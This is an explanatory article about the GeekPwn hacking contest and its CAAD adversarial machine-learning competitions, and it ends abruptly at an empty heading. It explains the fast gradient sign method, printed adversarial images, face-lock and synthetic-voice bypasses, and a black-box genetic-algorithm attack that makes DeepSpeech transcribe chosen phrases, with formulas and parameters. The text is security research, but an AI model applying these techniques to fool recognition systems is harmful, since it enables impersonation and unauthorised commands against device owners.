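# GeekPwn and Chinese hacking contests as venues for adversarial machine-learning competitions

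## How a Chinese hacking contest came to attack AI

GeekPwn is a hacking contest that KEEN, a computer-security company in Shanghai, started in 2014. Contestants break into phones, routers, drones and online services on stage before an audience, and win cash when the attack works. In 2016 the organisers added artificial intelligence as a target, and in the following years contestants attacked face recognition, voice recognition and programs that label images. In 2018 GeekPwn launched the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD), in which some teams tried to fool image classifiers and others tried to build classifiers that could resist these attacks. KEEN renamed the contest GEEKCON in 2023.

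Much of the record comes from the organiser. KEEN and GeekPwn issued the press releases, and GeekPwn supported the technology outlet TechNode's 2018 articles about it. Some of the record can be checked against newspapers, conference programmes and research papers.

### KEEN, KeenTeam and Keen Lab

In hackers' slang, to "pwn" a device is to take control of it. The best-known hacking contest, Pwn2Own, began in 2007 and takes place every year at the CanSecWest security conference. Zhejiang University (2016), reporting a win by two of its own hackers, said that contestants attack widely used software and mobile devices through previously unknown vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its makers never intended, and an exploit is the code that takes advantage of the flaw. In a 2015 profile, VICE described two contestants who had 30 minutes on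 stage to break Adobe Reader, did it in about one minute, and earned $22,500 each. Dennis Fisher, a security journalist, told the magazine that such attacks follow weeks or months of research.

One of those two contestants belonged to KeenTeam, the contest team of KEEN. Wang Qi, also known as Daniel Wang, founded KEEN in 2011 after working at Microsoft. He told TechNode (2018) that the decision to enter Pwn2Own dated from 2012, when services such as WeChat and Alipay were moving daily life onto phones. KeenTeam first competed in 2013, at the mobile edition of the contest in Tokyo, where it broke into an iPhone running iOS 7.0.3 within 30 seconds. It was the first Chinese team to take part in a Pwn2Own contest, according to Shanghai Daily's *Local geeks win big at hacking competition*.

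KeenTeam drew wider attention the next year, when, The Hacker News reported, it broke Apple's Safari browser in 20 seconds and Adobe Flash on Windows 8.1 in 15. *Chinese hacker cracks Safari, wins $62.5K, praises Apple’s security* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014) reported that Liang Chen carried out the Safari attack and won $62,500 for it. Chen had shut himself in a rented room for two months to prepare. KEEN's main business was finding flaws for large software companies, and prize money was a sideline. Wang said Microsoft, Google and Tencent, the Chinese internet company, were among the companies that had hired his team.

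The tie to Tencent then became much closer. KeenTeam's members were already competing together with Tencent employees at Pwn2Own in 2015. In January 2016 Tencent set up Keen Security Lab, usually called Keen Lab, which it describes on the lab's own page as "transformed from" Keen Team. Tencent does not explain there whether KEEN sold the team or the members changed employer one by one, but people clearly did move. James Fang, a former Microsoft employee who had helped to found KeenTeam, is listed as a co-founder of Keen Lab at Tencent in *Jiahong (James) Fang*, his speaker biography for the Black Hat security conference. In October 2016 the group won $215,000 at Mobile Pwn2Own as Tencent's team, as Leng (2016) reported in *Chinese hackers win US$215,000 for cracking Google Nexus, iPhones at global competition*.

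KEEN kept GeekPwn. Four months after Tencent opened its laboratory, a release from GeekPwn (2016) still listed Wang as the contest's founder and KEEN's chief executive. Yuhao Song, another KEEN co-founder, was still at the company and working on GeekPwn in 2017, according to the speakers' notes for Liu and Song's conference talk *Daily-Life Peeper*. After the separation, both sides claimed the same history. Tencent credits its laboratory's members with Pwn2Own titles in four consecutive years, a run that began under KeenTeam, and KEEN continued to advertise itself as the first Asian team to win prizes there. A Tencent team also entered KEEN's contest in Macau in May 2016 and won RMB 150,000 for taking over a Microsoft Surface Pro with a malicious PDF file.

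### What GeekPwn let people attack

GeekPwn's first programme covered vehicles, home utilities, wearables, entertainment, and phones and tablets, according to *$500,000 Prize Hacking Contest Prepared by GeekPwn to Attract Top White-Hat Hackers* (2014) by Trustlook, the mobile-security firm that co-hosted the contest in North America. Trustlook supplied Google Glass headsets, smart watches, Xbox consoles and small drones, which contestants could attack on a freestyle stage and also win.

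KEEN set out the general rule more fully in its release after the main 2016 contest (GeekPwn, 2016). An entry counted if the contestant took control of a target or obtained data from it without authorisation, under reasonable and realistic conditions. The target had to be in its original state, so contestants could not tamper with it, plant malicious software on it in advance or start with special privileges. KEEN contrasted this openness with Pwn2Own, which it described as limited to computers and mobile phones. The contrast was broadly fair. *Mobile Pwn2Own™ 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (Gorenc, 2017), the organisers' announcement of that year's event, described one contest for operating systems, servers and applications and a second for mobile platforms.

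A demonstration in Macau in May 2016 illustrates what "realistic" meant. Cao Yue, a doctoral student at the University of California, Riverside, hijacked other people's internet connections knowing only the victim's IP address. To slip false data into a connection, an attacker has to match both its port number and its sequence number, which have more than 280 trillion possible combinations. GeekPwn (2016) reported that Cao could find the right pair in one to two minutes by using a weakness in how Linux handled TCP. A fake login page then appeared on the victim's screen, and Cao could see whatever the victim typed into it. The victim had made no mistake, and nobody had touched the machine beforehand.

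GeekPwn also promised to report every vulnerability to the manufacturer. At the 2015 contest, hackers broke into more than 40 devices, including phones from Xiaomi and Huawei, drones from DJI and a payment terminal. Shanghai Daily's *Hackers fest points to risks in gadgets* (2015) quoted Huawei, Xiaomi and Qihoo 360 as confirming that they had received the reports. Sources differ on the total number of vulnerabilities. By late 2016 KEEN claimed "hundreds of high-risk vulnerabilities" since the first contest, while Shanghai Daily's *New gadgets open to risks over info security* (2016) put the number at over 100.

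GeekPwn's top prize in 2016, RMB 350,000, went to Nick Stephens of the hacking team Shellphish. He had found a chain of bugs in the part of a Huawei P9 Lite phone that is supposed to stay secure even when the rest of the phone is not. In a demonstration at the same festival, a stranger unlocked a hacked Huawei P9 with his own fingerprint. An attack like this gets past a recognition system by breaking the software around it, so it stops working once the maker repairs the bugs. GeekPwn next took up attacks on AI, which can make software give the wrong answer even when it runs exactly as its programmers wrote it.

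### The panda and the gibbon

An image classifier is a program that learns from many labelled pictures to label new ones, and it gives a degree of confidence with each label. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a picture of a panda that a classifier labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence. After they added a faint pattern of noise, the picture looked the same to a person, but the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. (Both figures come from University of Washington lecture slides.) Goodfellow, then at the AI company OpenAI, showed the panda at GeekPwn's Silicon Valley session in 2016, according to a 2018 TechNode article that GeekPwn supported.

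The altered panda is an adversarial example. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) define the term as input data modified very slightly with the intention of making a classifier misclassify it. Goodfellow's abstract for the talk *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* uses the term more loosely, for any input designed to make a model produce the wrong output, with a change that is "often" too subtle to see. The looser definition can include disguises and printed patterns that anyone can notice.

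The simplest way to make such an image is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and his colleagues introduced along with the panda. Slides from the Taiwanese hacker conference HITCON give it as:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y_true))

Here x is the original image, y_true is its correct label, and J, the loss, measures how wrong the model's answer is. Training adjusts the model's internal settings to make J small. The attacker keeps those settings fixed and changes the image instead. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each pixel value moves by the same amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss.

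The number ε is the perturbation limit, the most that any pixel value may change. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so under a limit of 8, a value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. A contest needs such a limit because an attacker could otherwise replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon and claim success.

A simplified model helps explain why such small changes can overturn a confident answer. Suppose the classifier multiplies each pixel value by its own weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, since every shift pushes the same way. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels itself out. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, a standard size for classifiers of that period, has 268,203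 values. If the weights are of similar size, the aligned shift moves the score about 518 times (the square root of 268,203) as far as random noise typically would. Real networks are not this simple, so the figure is only a guide, but it explains why a change that looks like random noise to a person can affect the model far more than random noise would.

The formula above describes a non-targeted attack, in which the attacker accepts any wrong answer. The model happened to label the panda a "gibbon". In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, puts that label into J in place of the true one, and moves each pixel value in the direction that makes the loss smaller. Targeted attacks are usually harder because the model has to output one particular label among what may be a thousand. Attackers can also take many small steps instead of one large step, recalculating the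 gradient each time, which generally makes the attack stronger against the model whose gradient they use.

In the white-box setting, the attacker can see inside the model, which is necessary to calculate a gradient. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, as is usual when attacking a company's product. Black-box attacks are possible because of transfer, meaning that an adversarial example that fools one model often fools another, even one that a different group trained on different data. An attacker can therefore build or download a substitute model, craft an image that fools it, and send that image to the real target.

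Kurakin and Goodfellow's slides for *Physical Adversarial Examples* describe an early attack by Nicolas Papernot and his colleagues on three classifiers that ran on remote servers and were trained to read handwritten digits. After 6,400 queries, the first classifier misread 84.24% of their adversarial images. The second misread 96.19% after 800 queries, and the third misread 97.72% after 2,000. Digits are an easy case, with ten labels and small grey images, so these rates are weak evidence of how a commercial face-recognition service would fare.

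### From a file to a photograph

Goodfellow's list of his talks, reposted by Tencent Cloud, also gives *Physical Adversarial Examples* as the title of his presentation and live demonstration at GeekPwn 2016. He shared the stage with Alexey Kurakin of Google Brain, then Google's machine-learning research group. The text of the slides mentions a school bus that a model mistook for an ostrich and a bird it mistook for an airplane, but no panda, so the report that the panda was shown that day comes only from TechNode.

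The talk's main subject, adversarial images that still work when photographed, suited a hacking contest better than the panda image did. Altering a digital image pixel by pixel requires access to the file, but in many realistic attacks the model takes its input from a camera and the attacker has no file to alter. Kurakin and Goodfellow printed pairs of normal and adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone, used a program to crop each photograph and warp it to the size the classifier expected, and classified the result. Up to 87% of the adversarial images still fooled the model. The slide for the live demonstration has the labels "library" and "washer", which suggests that the audience saw a model mistake a picture of a library for a washing machine.

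The two speakers qualified their result. They had worked with full access to the model. The 87% figure applied to only one method, which a defender could resist through adversarial training (training the model on adversarial examples along with ordinary ones). Other methods did much worse when the images were printed on paper. Many of the errors were harmless, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another. The speakers wrote that getting a model to classify a photograph as a particular chosen thing was "REALLY hard". GeekPwn's release left out most of these caveats and told readers that the research "can cheat machine learning easily".

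Two other speakers at the 2016 event discussed AI. Clarence Chio, a security researcher and Stanford graduate, demonstrated Deep-Pwning, a software framework for attacking machine-learning systems. His targets included malware filters and image classifiers. George Hotz, the hacker known as Geohot and founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that AI was still far from daily life but that self-driving cars made its security an essential topic.

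### Why Wang Qi took on AI

Wang gave his reasons in the TechNode interview, after the Las Vegas edition of August 2018. He said he started from the "generational confrontation network", evidently a literal rendering of the Chinese for generative adversarial network. This led him to ask whether he could make a "dirty sample" that would confuse an AI system, and what would happen if he did. Small changes were enough to disorient simple systems, and he concluded that the consequences for everyday life were serious.

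This account somewhat confuses adversarial examples with generative adversarial networks, another of Goodfellow's inventions. A generative adversarial network trains two networks against each other. One produces imitations, of photographs for example, and the other tries to tell them from the real thing. An attacker may use one to produce adversarial examples but does not need to, and the panda involved none. The mix-up probably comes from the shared word "adversarial" and the shared inventor. GeekPwn (2017) likewise introduced Goodfellow as the inventor of the networks before describing his work on fooling image recognition.

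The rest of Wang's reasoning came from conventional security. He holds that computer security is a contest between people, because people write the software and make mistakes in it. Companies first make a product work and think about attackers later, so somebody has to examine it as an attacker would. Nobody can remove every flaw, so the aim is to reduce vulnerabilities and make attacks harder. In an earlier promotional piece in TechNode (2018), he called hackers and AI "frienemies", meaning that each improves by struggling with the other. GeekPwn's 2017 release also gave a more practical motive, which was that criminals were already getting violent, pornographic and terrorist pictures past the systems that classify images online.

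This reasoning may not carry over well to AI. When Cao Yue showed his hijacking attack, he could point to the TCP rules and Linux code that made it possible, and he expected an upgrade to fix the problem. In the case of the panda, the classifier had learned its task from examples, and there was no faulty line of code to correct. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) wrote in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that no completely effective defence against adversarial examples yet existed, and speculated about whether one ever would. A contest that reports bugs to manufacturers relies on them being able to act on the reports. That was much less certain with adversarial examples, which is a reason for a contest to score defences as well as attacks, as CAAD later did.

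### When the interest in AI began

GeekPwn's own accounts differ on when the contest began to focus on AI security. In August 2018, KEEN wrote in *GeekPwn 2018 Las Vegas* (2018) that the contest had focused on AI security since it began in 2014. Three months later, GeekPwn (2018) dated the start of that focus to 2015.

The programmes do not support dating GeekPwn's first AI contest to 2014. Trustlook listed five areas for that year, none of which concerned AI. Shanghai Daily's report on the 2015 contest mentions phones, drones, routers and a payment terminal. Wang told the paper that the risky sectors were smart home appliances, drones and robotics, wearable computing, and services that link online orders to offline businesses. The Macau contest in May 2016 had six categories, none of which concerned AI.

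There is slightly more evidence for the 2015 claim. In June 2017 KEEN wrote that it had begun researching adversarial machine learning, and recruiting people for it, at the end of 2015. That may be true of work inside the company, but the evidence is KEEN's own statement. In the same release, KEEN wrote that Goodfellow's 2016 talk "triggered GeekPwn's attention", which fits poorly with a research programme already a year old.

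GeekPwn's shift toward AI was visible in late 2016, when its rules listed chatbots, visual recognition and voice recognition among the permitted targets. KEEN also warned Shanghai Daily that AI was bringing new risks to consumers. But the successful attacks that KEEN and the newspaper reported were still against targets such as phones, a games console, a game engine, drones, robots and smart cars, and AI featured mainly in the talks. In 2017, GeekPwn gave AI its own session, with prizes.

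## Three ways past a face or voice recogniser

The 2017 AI session took two kinds of entry. Contestants attacked an AI system in "PWN AI" and used AI to attack something else in "AI PWN". GeekPwn accepted a PWN AI entry if the contestant exploited a vulnerability to stop the system working or make it reach a wrong decision. The target could be any publicly available AI service or product, or a software library or framework that developers use to build and run models. GeekPwn gave TensorFlow, TorchNet and Caffe as examples.

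The fields included computer vision, voice recognition, language processing, autonomous driving and malware detection. GeekPwn suggested entries such as unlocking a phone with any face, making a self-driving system miss particular obstacles, and using a flaw in a framework to stop an AI system working in certain situations. For AI PWN, it suggested passing an authentication check with a synthetic copy of someone's voice, working out a password from video of a person's hands, and solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs.

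Under these rules, only the effect of an attack mattered. A contestant could get past a phone's face recognition by holding up a photograph of the owner, wearing a pattern that misleads the recognition model, or breaking into the phone and replacing the owner's face data. These attacks would look much the same to an audience, but the phone's maker would have to fix a different problem for each.

### Inside a face lock

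When someone registers with a face lock, a camera photographs the face and a trained model turns the picture into a list of numbers called a template, which the lock stores. When a person later stands at the door, the model makes a new list from a new picture, and the lock opens if the two lists are close enough. A voice lock does the same with a microphone, and its template is called a voiceprint.

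In their talk *Biometric Authentication Under Threat*, Chen, Ma and Ma (2019) of Tencent's Xuanwu Lab divided biometric authentication into four stages: collecting the face or voice, preprocessing it, checking that a living person is present (liveness detection), and matching features. They noted that the same process is used for device unlocking, app logins, password recovery and legal identity checks.

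An attacker can target a face or voice recogniser's sensor, its learned model, or the ordinary software and database around them. GeekPwn's events included an attack on each, but the evidence is uneven. A news outlet reported the database break-in, a promotional article covers the voice imitations in half a sentence, and a research paper describes the attack on a speech model in full.

### A door that opened for any face

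GeekPwn's Shanghai event in October 2017 involved 80 security experts and 40 target devices and services, according to Zhu's *Experts try to hack smart devices at Shanghai contest* (2017). One contestant, who used the name tyy, took two and a half minutes to get past a face-recognition door lock. Yicai Global (2017) reported that she was a computer-science graduate of Zhejiang University and that she used bugs in the system to make it accept any face. She explained that an attacker could directly modify the face information stored in the system.

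Yicai Global did not describe the bugs, but the principle is simple. The lock stores data on the people it should let through. Anyone who can change that data without permission can put a different face there, and the lock will then open for the new face because the camera's picture matches the stored record. The recognition model works correctly, so even a perfect one would have given no protection. Nobody has to alter an image, so this was not an adversarial example.

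The same contestant then broke into four bicycle-sharing apps in under a minute. She extracted a user's routes, riding times, location and account balance, and copied the data to a second phone, whose owner could then hire a bicycle without the first user's knowledge. Both her attacks targeted the records a system uses to tell people apart, although the bicycle apps did not rely on face recognition. The hackers had targeted such records a year earlier, when they got a Huawei phone to accept a stranger's fingerprint.

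Flaws in machine-learning frameworks, which GeekPwn also accepted, belong in the same category as the door lock bug. TensorFlow and Caffe can crash or mishandle data like any other program. A flaw in a framework could do more damage than a bug in one lock, because every product built on the framework may inherit it. Finding such a flaw takes conventional hacking skills and little knowledge of how models learn.

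### Photographs, masks and borrowed voices

An attack on the sensor can be much cruder. Sixth Tone's *Facial-Recognition Smart Lockers Hacked by Fourth-Graders* reports that members of a primary-school science club in Jiaxing, in eastern China, found they could open face-recognition parcel lockers with photographs. The locker company, which claimed to run the world's largest network of delivery lockers, said it had suspended the feature, which was still a pilot.

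Better cameras make a face harder to imitate. Schneier (2017), in *Apple FaceID Hacked*, reported a claim by the Vietnamese security firm Bkav that it had unlocked an iPhone X with a composite mask of 3-D-printed plastic, silicone, make-up and paper cutouts. Nobody had independently confirmed the claim, but Schneier, a security expert, had no doubt that it was true. He was not alarmed, since authentication always trades some security for convenience.

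Five groups at GeekPwn's 2017 Shanghai event used AI speech synthesis to get past a voice-authentication system, according to 环球网's *全球顶尖黑客大赛GeekPwn2018喊你去拉斯维加斯* (2018), a call for contestants on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. The article also mentions a robot arm that used AI to imitate human handwriting. It doesn't name the voice system or the groups, give any scores, or say how many groups tried, so a success rate can't be calculated. In its call for entries, GeekPwn had asked for synthetic speech that passed "with high probability", which suggests that one lucky pass was not supposed to be enough, but it didn't set a figure.

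Other researchers have measured how well voice checks resist imitation. A voice check accepts a speaker whose voice matches the stored voiceprint closely enough to meet a set threshold. A stricter threshold admits fewer impostors but rejects more rightful users. Researchers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both errors are equally common.

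In *The ASVspoof 2017 Challenge*, Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues described an international evaluation of ways to detect replayed recordings. Their speaker-verification system had an equal error rate of 1.76% against ordinary impostors and 31.46% against replayed recordings. A threshold strict enough to reject nearly a third of rightful users would therefore still accept nearly a third of the recordings, and a more lenient one would accept more. The organisers' first challenge, in 2015, had concentrated on synthetic and converted speech, but by 2017 they thought replay was arguably the greatest threat.

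A replay fails if the lock asks for a phrase that the victim was never recorded saying. With speech synthesis, the attacker can type any phrase and have it spoken in the victim's voice, which is why the 2017 demonstration was interesting even though little about it was documented.

Later work supports the general result. Cianfarani, Cryan and colleagues (2021), at the University of Chicago, tested synthetic speech on human listeners, speaker-recognition systems and voice sign-in systems, and found that it could reliably fool both people and machines. *Voiceprint Mimicry Attack Towards Speaker Verification System in Smart Home*, by Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2020) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presents an attack that disguises a malicious command as one from a legitimate user. They wrote that most voice-controlled systems relied on speaker verification to keep out replays and other voice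 attacks. Speaker verification was already a weak safeguard, given the error rates from the 2017 challenge.

Imitating a voice has since become easier. *Speech Deepfake Attribution* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that current tools can produce highly natural speech in a particular person's voice from a few seconds of audio. A short voice message could supply that much. The error rates from 2017 do not measure today's risk, because they describe replays and older verification systems, and both the attacks and the defences have changed since.

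Some newer defences give the speaker something to react to. Wuhan University's *WHU research accepted for IEEE S&P 2025* (2025) describes a liveness test based on the Lombard effect, the way people involuntarily change how they speak in noisy surroundings. A recording made in a quiet room does not change when the room becomes noisy, so the test seems secure against fixed recordings. It may be less secure against a synthesiser that can imitate the change quickly enough.

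Companies have also run contests for defenders. FinVolution, a financial-technology company in Shanghai, held one in 2024 on telling synthetic voices from real ones. In Shine's *Competition held to stop voice deepfakes*, Lv Qiang, a scientist at the company and a judge, said that fake-voice detection was less accurate than face recognition. He was comparing two different tasks, spotting a fake and identifying a person, so his remark does not show that a voice lock is easier to fool than a face lock.

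### Changing the words without changing the voice

The voice contest was about identifying who is speaking. Speech recognition, which works out what a person has said, is a different task and usually uses a separate model. 冀's *物联网安全*, a Zhejiang University course on the security of connected devices, accordingly teaches attacks on speech content and attacks on voiceprints as different topics. An attacker who wants to give orders to a voice assistant may not need to sound like anyone in particular.

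At GeekPwn's Las Vegas event in August 2018, Rohan Taori and Amog Kamsetty of the University of California, Berkeley, gave a talk on attacking speech recognition. The research paper describes a targeted attack, which makes the system output exactly the phrase the attacker wants. KEEN wrongly summarised the talk as showing that small disturbances made it "impossible to achieve correct predictions of specific targets".

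Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, gave the example of a television advertisement with added noise that people would barely notice but that Amazon's Alexa would transcribe as an order for 100 headphones. They tested their attack on DeepSpeech, a recogniser that Baidu designed and Mozilla published as open-source software.

DeepSpeech converts the sound into a spectrogram, a chart of which frequencies are present at each moment. It then gives a probability, fifty times a second, for each letter of the alphabet, a space and a special blank symbol. The simplest decoding method takes the most likely symbol at each moment, merges neighbouring repeats and deletes the blanks. If the blank is written as "-", "aab--b" becomes "abb".

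Many different sequences of symbols therefore produce the same phrase. The probability of a phrase p is

Pr(p | y) = Σ_{π : C(π) = p} ∏ᵢ yⁱ(πᵢ)

Here y is the model's output probabilities, π is one possible sequence of symbols, and C is the rule that merges repeats and deletes blanks. The sum adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that C turns into the phrase p, where each sequence's probability is the product of its symbols' probabilities. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss is the negative logarithm of this sum, and it is small when the model is close to producing the phrase. An attacker can use the loss to tell that a change in the sound has helped even before the transcript changes.

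With full access to DeepSpeech, an attacker can calculate the gradient of this loss and follow it, as in the panda attack. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner did this earlier in 2018, after working out how to carry the gradient back through the conversion from sound to spectrogram. According to the Berkeley paper, they succeeded every time, with audio over 99.9% similar to the original. Taori and colleagues wanted an attack that didn't need the gradient, and began with a genetic algorithm, a trial-and-error method loosely modelled on evolution.

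The algorithm starts with a set of identical copies of the original recording. In every round it scores each copy by its CTC loss for the target phrase and picks parents from among the best. Each new copy takes about half its sound values from one parent and half from another, and the algorithm then adds random noise to some of these values. A filter removes the part of the noise below 7 kHz, because human ears are less sensitive to high frequencies. The recordings contain nothing above 8 kHz, so the remaining noise lies between 7 and 8 kHz.

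Rare noise makes little progress, and constant noise ruins the recording. The researchers therefore let the mutation probability p, the chance that any one value receives noise, vary from round to round:

p_new = α × p_old + β / |current score − previous score|

The constants α and β weight the old probability and the latest change in score. When the best score barely improves, the denominator is small and the probability rises, so several changes can build up and get the search out of a dead end. When the score is improving quickly, the added term shrinks and the search settles.

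Random changes become inefficient near the end, when only a few values still need to change, so the program switches to estimating the gradient once the transcript is within two character edits of the target. It nudges a single sound value and measures how the loss responds, which gives an estimate of one component of the gradient without access to the model's internals. Doing this for every value in a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries to the model per step, so the researchers tested only 100 randomly chosen values per round.

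They ran the attack on 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of speech. The target for each recording was two random words from the 1,000 most common in English, and each attack ran for at most 3,000 rounds. The transcript matched the target exactly in 35% of cases, and in 22% it did so within the first 1,000 rounds. The final transcript differed from the target by 2.3 characters on average. The altered audio had a correlation of 94.6% with the original.

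The paper's abstract leads with a more flattering figure, a "targeted attack similarity" of 89.25%. To calculate it, Taori and colleagues divided the number of wrong characters by the length of the original transcript, not of the target phrase. A two-word target might have about eleven characters, so 2.3 errors would give a similarity of about 79%. They argued that a near miss can still count as a success because people and speech systems tolerate typing errors. That may be true for some commands, but the 35% figure is a safer guide to how often an attacker would get exactly what he wanted.

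The exact rate was low because DeepSpeech can output phrases of any length, so the attacker has to produce one particular answer out of millions. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava had earlier used a genetic algorithm against a model that only chose among up to 50 single words, and Taori and colleagues reported that attack's success rate as 87%.

The experiment was also easier for the attacker than a real living room would be. Taori and colleagues described an adversary who receives only the transcribed text, but their own program also used the model's probabilities for every character, which the maker of a commercial assistant has no reason to reveal. They set DeepSpeech to consider only one candidate transcript at each moment instead of the usual 500, though they acknowledged that keeping 500 makes it more robust. They also gave the altered files directly to DeepSpeech, so the sound never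 passed through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. An ordinary phone line, which carries little above about 3.4 kHz, would remove most of the noise they added.

The paper is therefore a demonstration of principle, as its conclusion acknowledges. Five years later, *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio*, a 2023 survey, still gave the 35% figure and concluded that black-box attacks on speech recognition needed more work to become accurate. The survey also covers a different approach, a single "universal" disturbance meant to spoil the transcription of many recordings. This attack is non-targeted, so it could stop an assistant from understanding its owner but could not make it place an order.

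In October 2019, 环球网's *GeekPwn2019打响极客下一战,剑指产业互联网安全* (2019) announced that GeekPwn's CAAD would include a speech adversarial-example challenge, alongside the image contest and a challenge to make people "invisible" to a camera. Contestants were to make speech recognition misinterpret its input, and the organisers promised to show the audience how adversarial examples work in a real environment. The CAAD entrants included postgraduate students from Tsinghua University, Zhejiang University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, and AI-security researchers from Tencent.

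This preview, published two days before the event, does not give the rules of the speech task. The task was considerably harder than the Berkeley experiment if contestants had to play their audio through the air to a microphone, but much the same if they could submit files to a recogniser and read its probabilities.

Learned face models can fail in a similar way. Yicai Global's *Chinese Hackers Crack Amazon Code So That Anyone Can Be Arnold Schwarzenegger* reports how a GeekPwn team fooled Amazon's celebrity recognition.

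### What a maker can patch

Only one of the three kinds of attack, the one on the surrounding software, has a straightforward patch. The door lock's maker can find the code that lets an outsider change the stored faces, make it check for permission, and send out an update, after which the same attack should fail every time. GeekPwn's practice of warning companies so they could fix flaws, which Shanghai Daily described in 2016, suits this kind of problem well.

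GeekPwn made a similar distinction for 2018, when it split its open contest into "vulnerability-based" and "non-vulnerability-based" challenges. 环球网 illustrated the first with the previous year's face lock entry, which it attributed to a "logic error", and the second with that year's synthetic voices. Adversarial examples fit this scheme poorly because they lead a target into a wrong decision, which the vulnerability-based challenge covered, but do so without exploiting a bug. CAAD took them out of the open contest and gave them their own rules.

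A maker cannot stop a photograph from resembling a face or a good synthesiser from resembling a voice, but it can add liveness detection. A software update may be enough if the sensor already captures the necessary information. A locker with one ordinary camera will not gain depth vision from new software, so the maker must replace the hardware or, as the parcel company did, switch the feature off. Liveness detection can also be attacked. Chen and colleagues devoted part of their talk to injecting video and audio at the hardware level, which lets the attacker supply the data without holding anything up to the lens.

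The maker of a learned model can release a new version that is harder to fool, for instance after adversarial training. The new version will probably have adversarial examples of its own, but the maker can still block particular methods. Against the Berkeley attack, a company could keep the character probabilities secret, restore the search over 500 candidate transcripts, or filter out sound above 7 kHz. An attacker who learned of the filter could move the noise to lower frequencies, but that would make it easier to hear.

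The more dependable remedy for a voice assistant is in the ordinary software around the model. If the assistant asks for a code before it buys anything, a doctored advertisement can still produce the wrong transcript, but the transcript alone will not place an order.

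## The 2018 online competition: rules, scoring and results

Most of CAAD took place online. Teams registered between 10 May and 31 August 2018 and submitted programs, and GeekPwn announced the winners at its Shanghai event on 24 October. The rules were almost the same as those of a competition that Google Brain had organised the year before for NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The best defence scored 50.6%, down from over 90% in 2017, largely because the organisers had changed how they counted correct answers.

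### Organisers and judges

In April 2018 环球网 announced CAAD as a joint project of GeekPwn, Google Brain and the University of California, Berkeley. It named three judges: Ian Goodfellow and Alexey Kurakin of Google Brain, and Dawn Song, a professor of computer science at Berkeley. Two months later TechNode, in an article that GeekPwn supported, called the same three co-directors. Its list of advisers and judges included Kurakin and Song but not Goodfellow, and added Zhu Jun, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, and Wang Haibing, the director of GeekPwn Lab.

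Most of these people had met at the NIPS 2017 competition. Kurakin and Goodfellow had organised it, and Song was the invited speaker at the conference session about it, according to the programme, *Competition I* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017). Zhu belonged to TSAIL, the Tsinghua machine-learning group that won all three of the competition's tracks. CAAD was in effect a second edition of that competition, hosted by a hacking contest and with a $100,000 prize fund.

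### From a program to a score

CAAD had three tracks: non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. A team could enter more than one. Attack entrants wrote programs that altered images to fool an unknown classifier. In the targeted track, each image came with a wrong label, and the program had to make the classifier assign that label. Defence entrants wrote classifiers.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of how submitted programs were run, though it describes the 2017 competition. CAAD used nearly identical rules the following year, according to *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018), the report of the team that won both attack tracks.

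The organisers ran every attack program on a secret set of photographs and clipped any change that exceeded the perturbation limit. They then ran every defence on every altered photograph and compared its labels with the true ones. Attack programs could not query a defence and adjust their images based on the output, and the defenders did not know which attacks they would face. Success in the attack tracks therefore depended on attacks transferring between models, or on guessing which public models the defenders would use.

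The 2017 final tested 91 non-targeted and 65 targeted attacks against 107 defences on 5,000 photographs, which required more than 80 million classifications. CAAD was smaller. Xie, Wu and colleagues, who won the defence track, reported in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) that more than 20 teams entered a defence and that the defences faced 48 attackers. GeekPwn reported nearly a hundred teams, which may include some that registered but never reached the final.

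The photographs resembled those in ImageNet, a large public collection sorted into 1,000 categories. For the 2017 competition, the organisers gathered pictures that no public dataset contained, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. Entrants could not have trained on these pictures, but the method favoured pictures that are easy for a classifier to label. Inception-v3, a standard classifier of the time, mislabelled only 3.1% of the 1,000 unaltered development images. CAAD's final images were also secret and similar to ImageNet.

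NorthwestSec, a team of independent security researchers, showed in a recorded talk that the organisers had spread the target labels for targeted attacks evenly and at random over the 1,000 categories (*How to leverage the open-source information to make an effective adversarial attack/defense*, GeekPwn, 2018). An attacker might therefore have to make a classifier label a dog as a teapot, which is usually harder than making it choose another breed of dog.

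An attack earned one point each time it fooled one defence on one image. Its score was the share of all possible points:

score(a) = (1 / |D|N) Σ_{d ∈ D} Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) ≠ yₖ]

Here a is the attack, D is the set of defences, N is the number of images, Iₖ is one of the images and yₖ is its true label. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. For a targeted attack, the statement becomes "the defence's answer is the target label". In 2017 the organisers scored a defence d in the same way, as an average over the set A of all attacks:

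score(d) = (1 / |A|N) Σ_{a ∈ A} Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ]

An attack that crashed or ran out of time on an image got no points for that image, and the organisers left the attack out when they scored the defences. They treated failed defences the same way when they scored the attacks. The point totals that Kurakin and colleagues published imply that 145 of the 156 attacks and 105 of the 107 defences counted towards other teams' scores.

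### What changed after 2017

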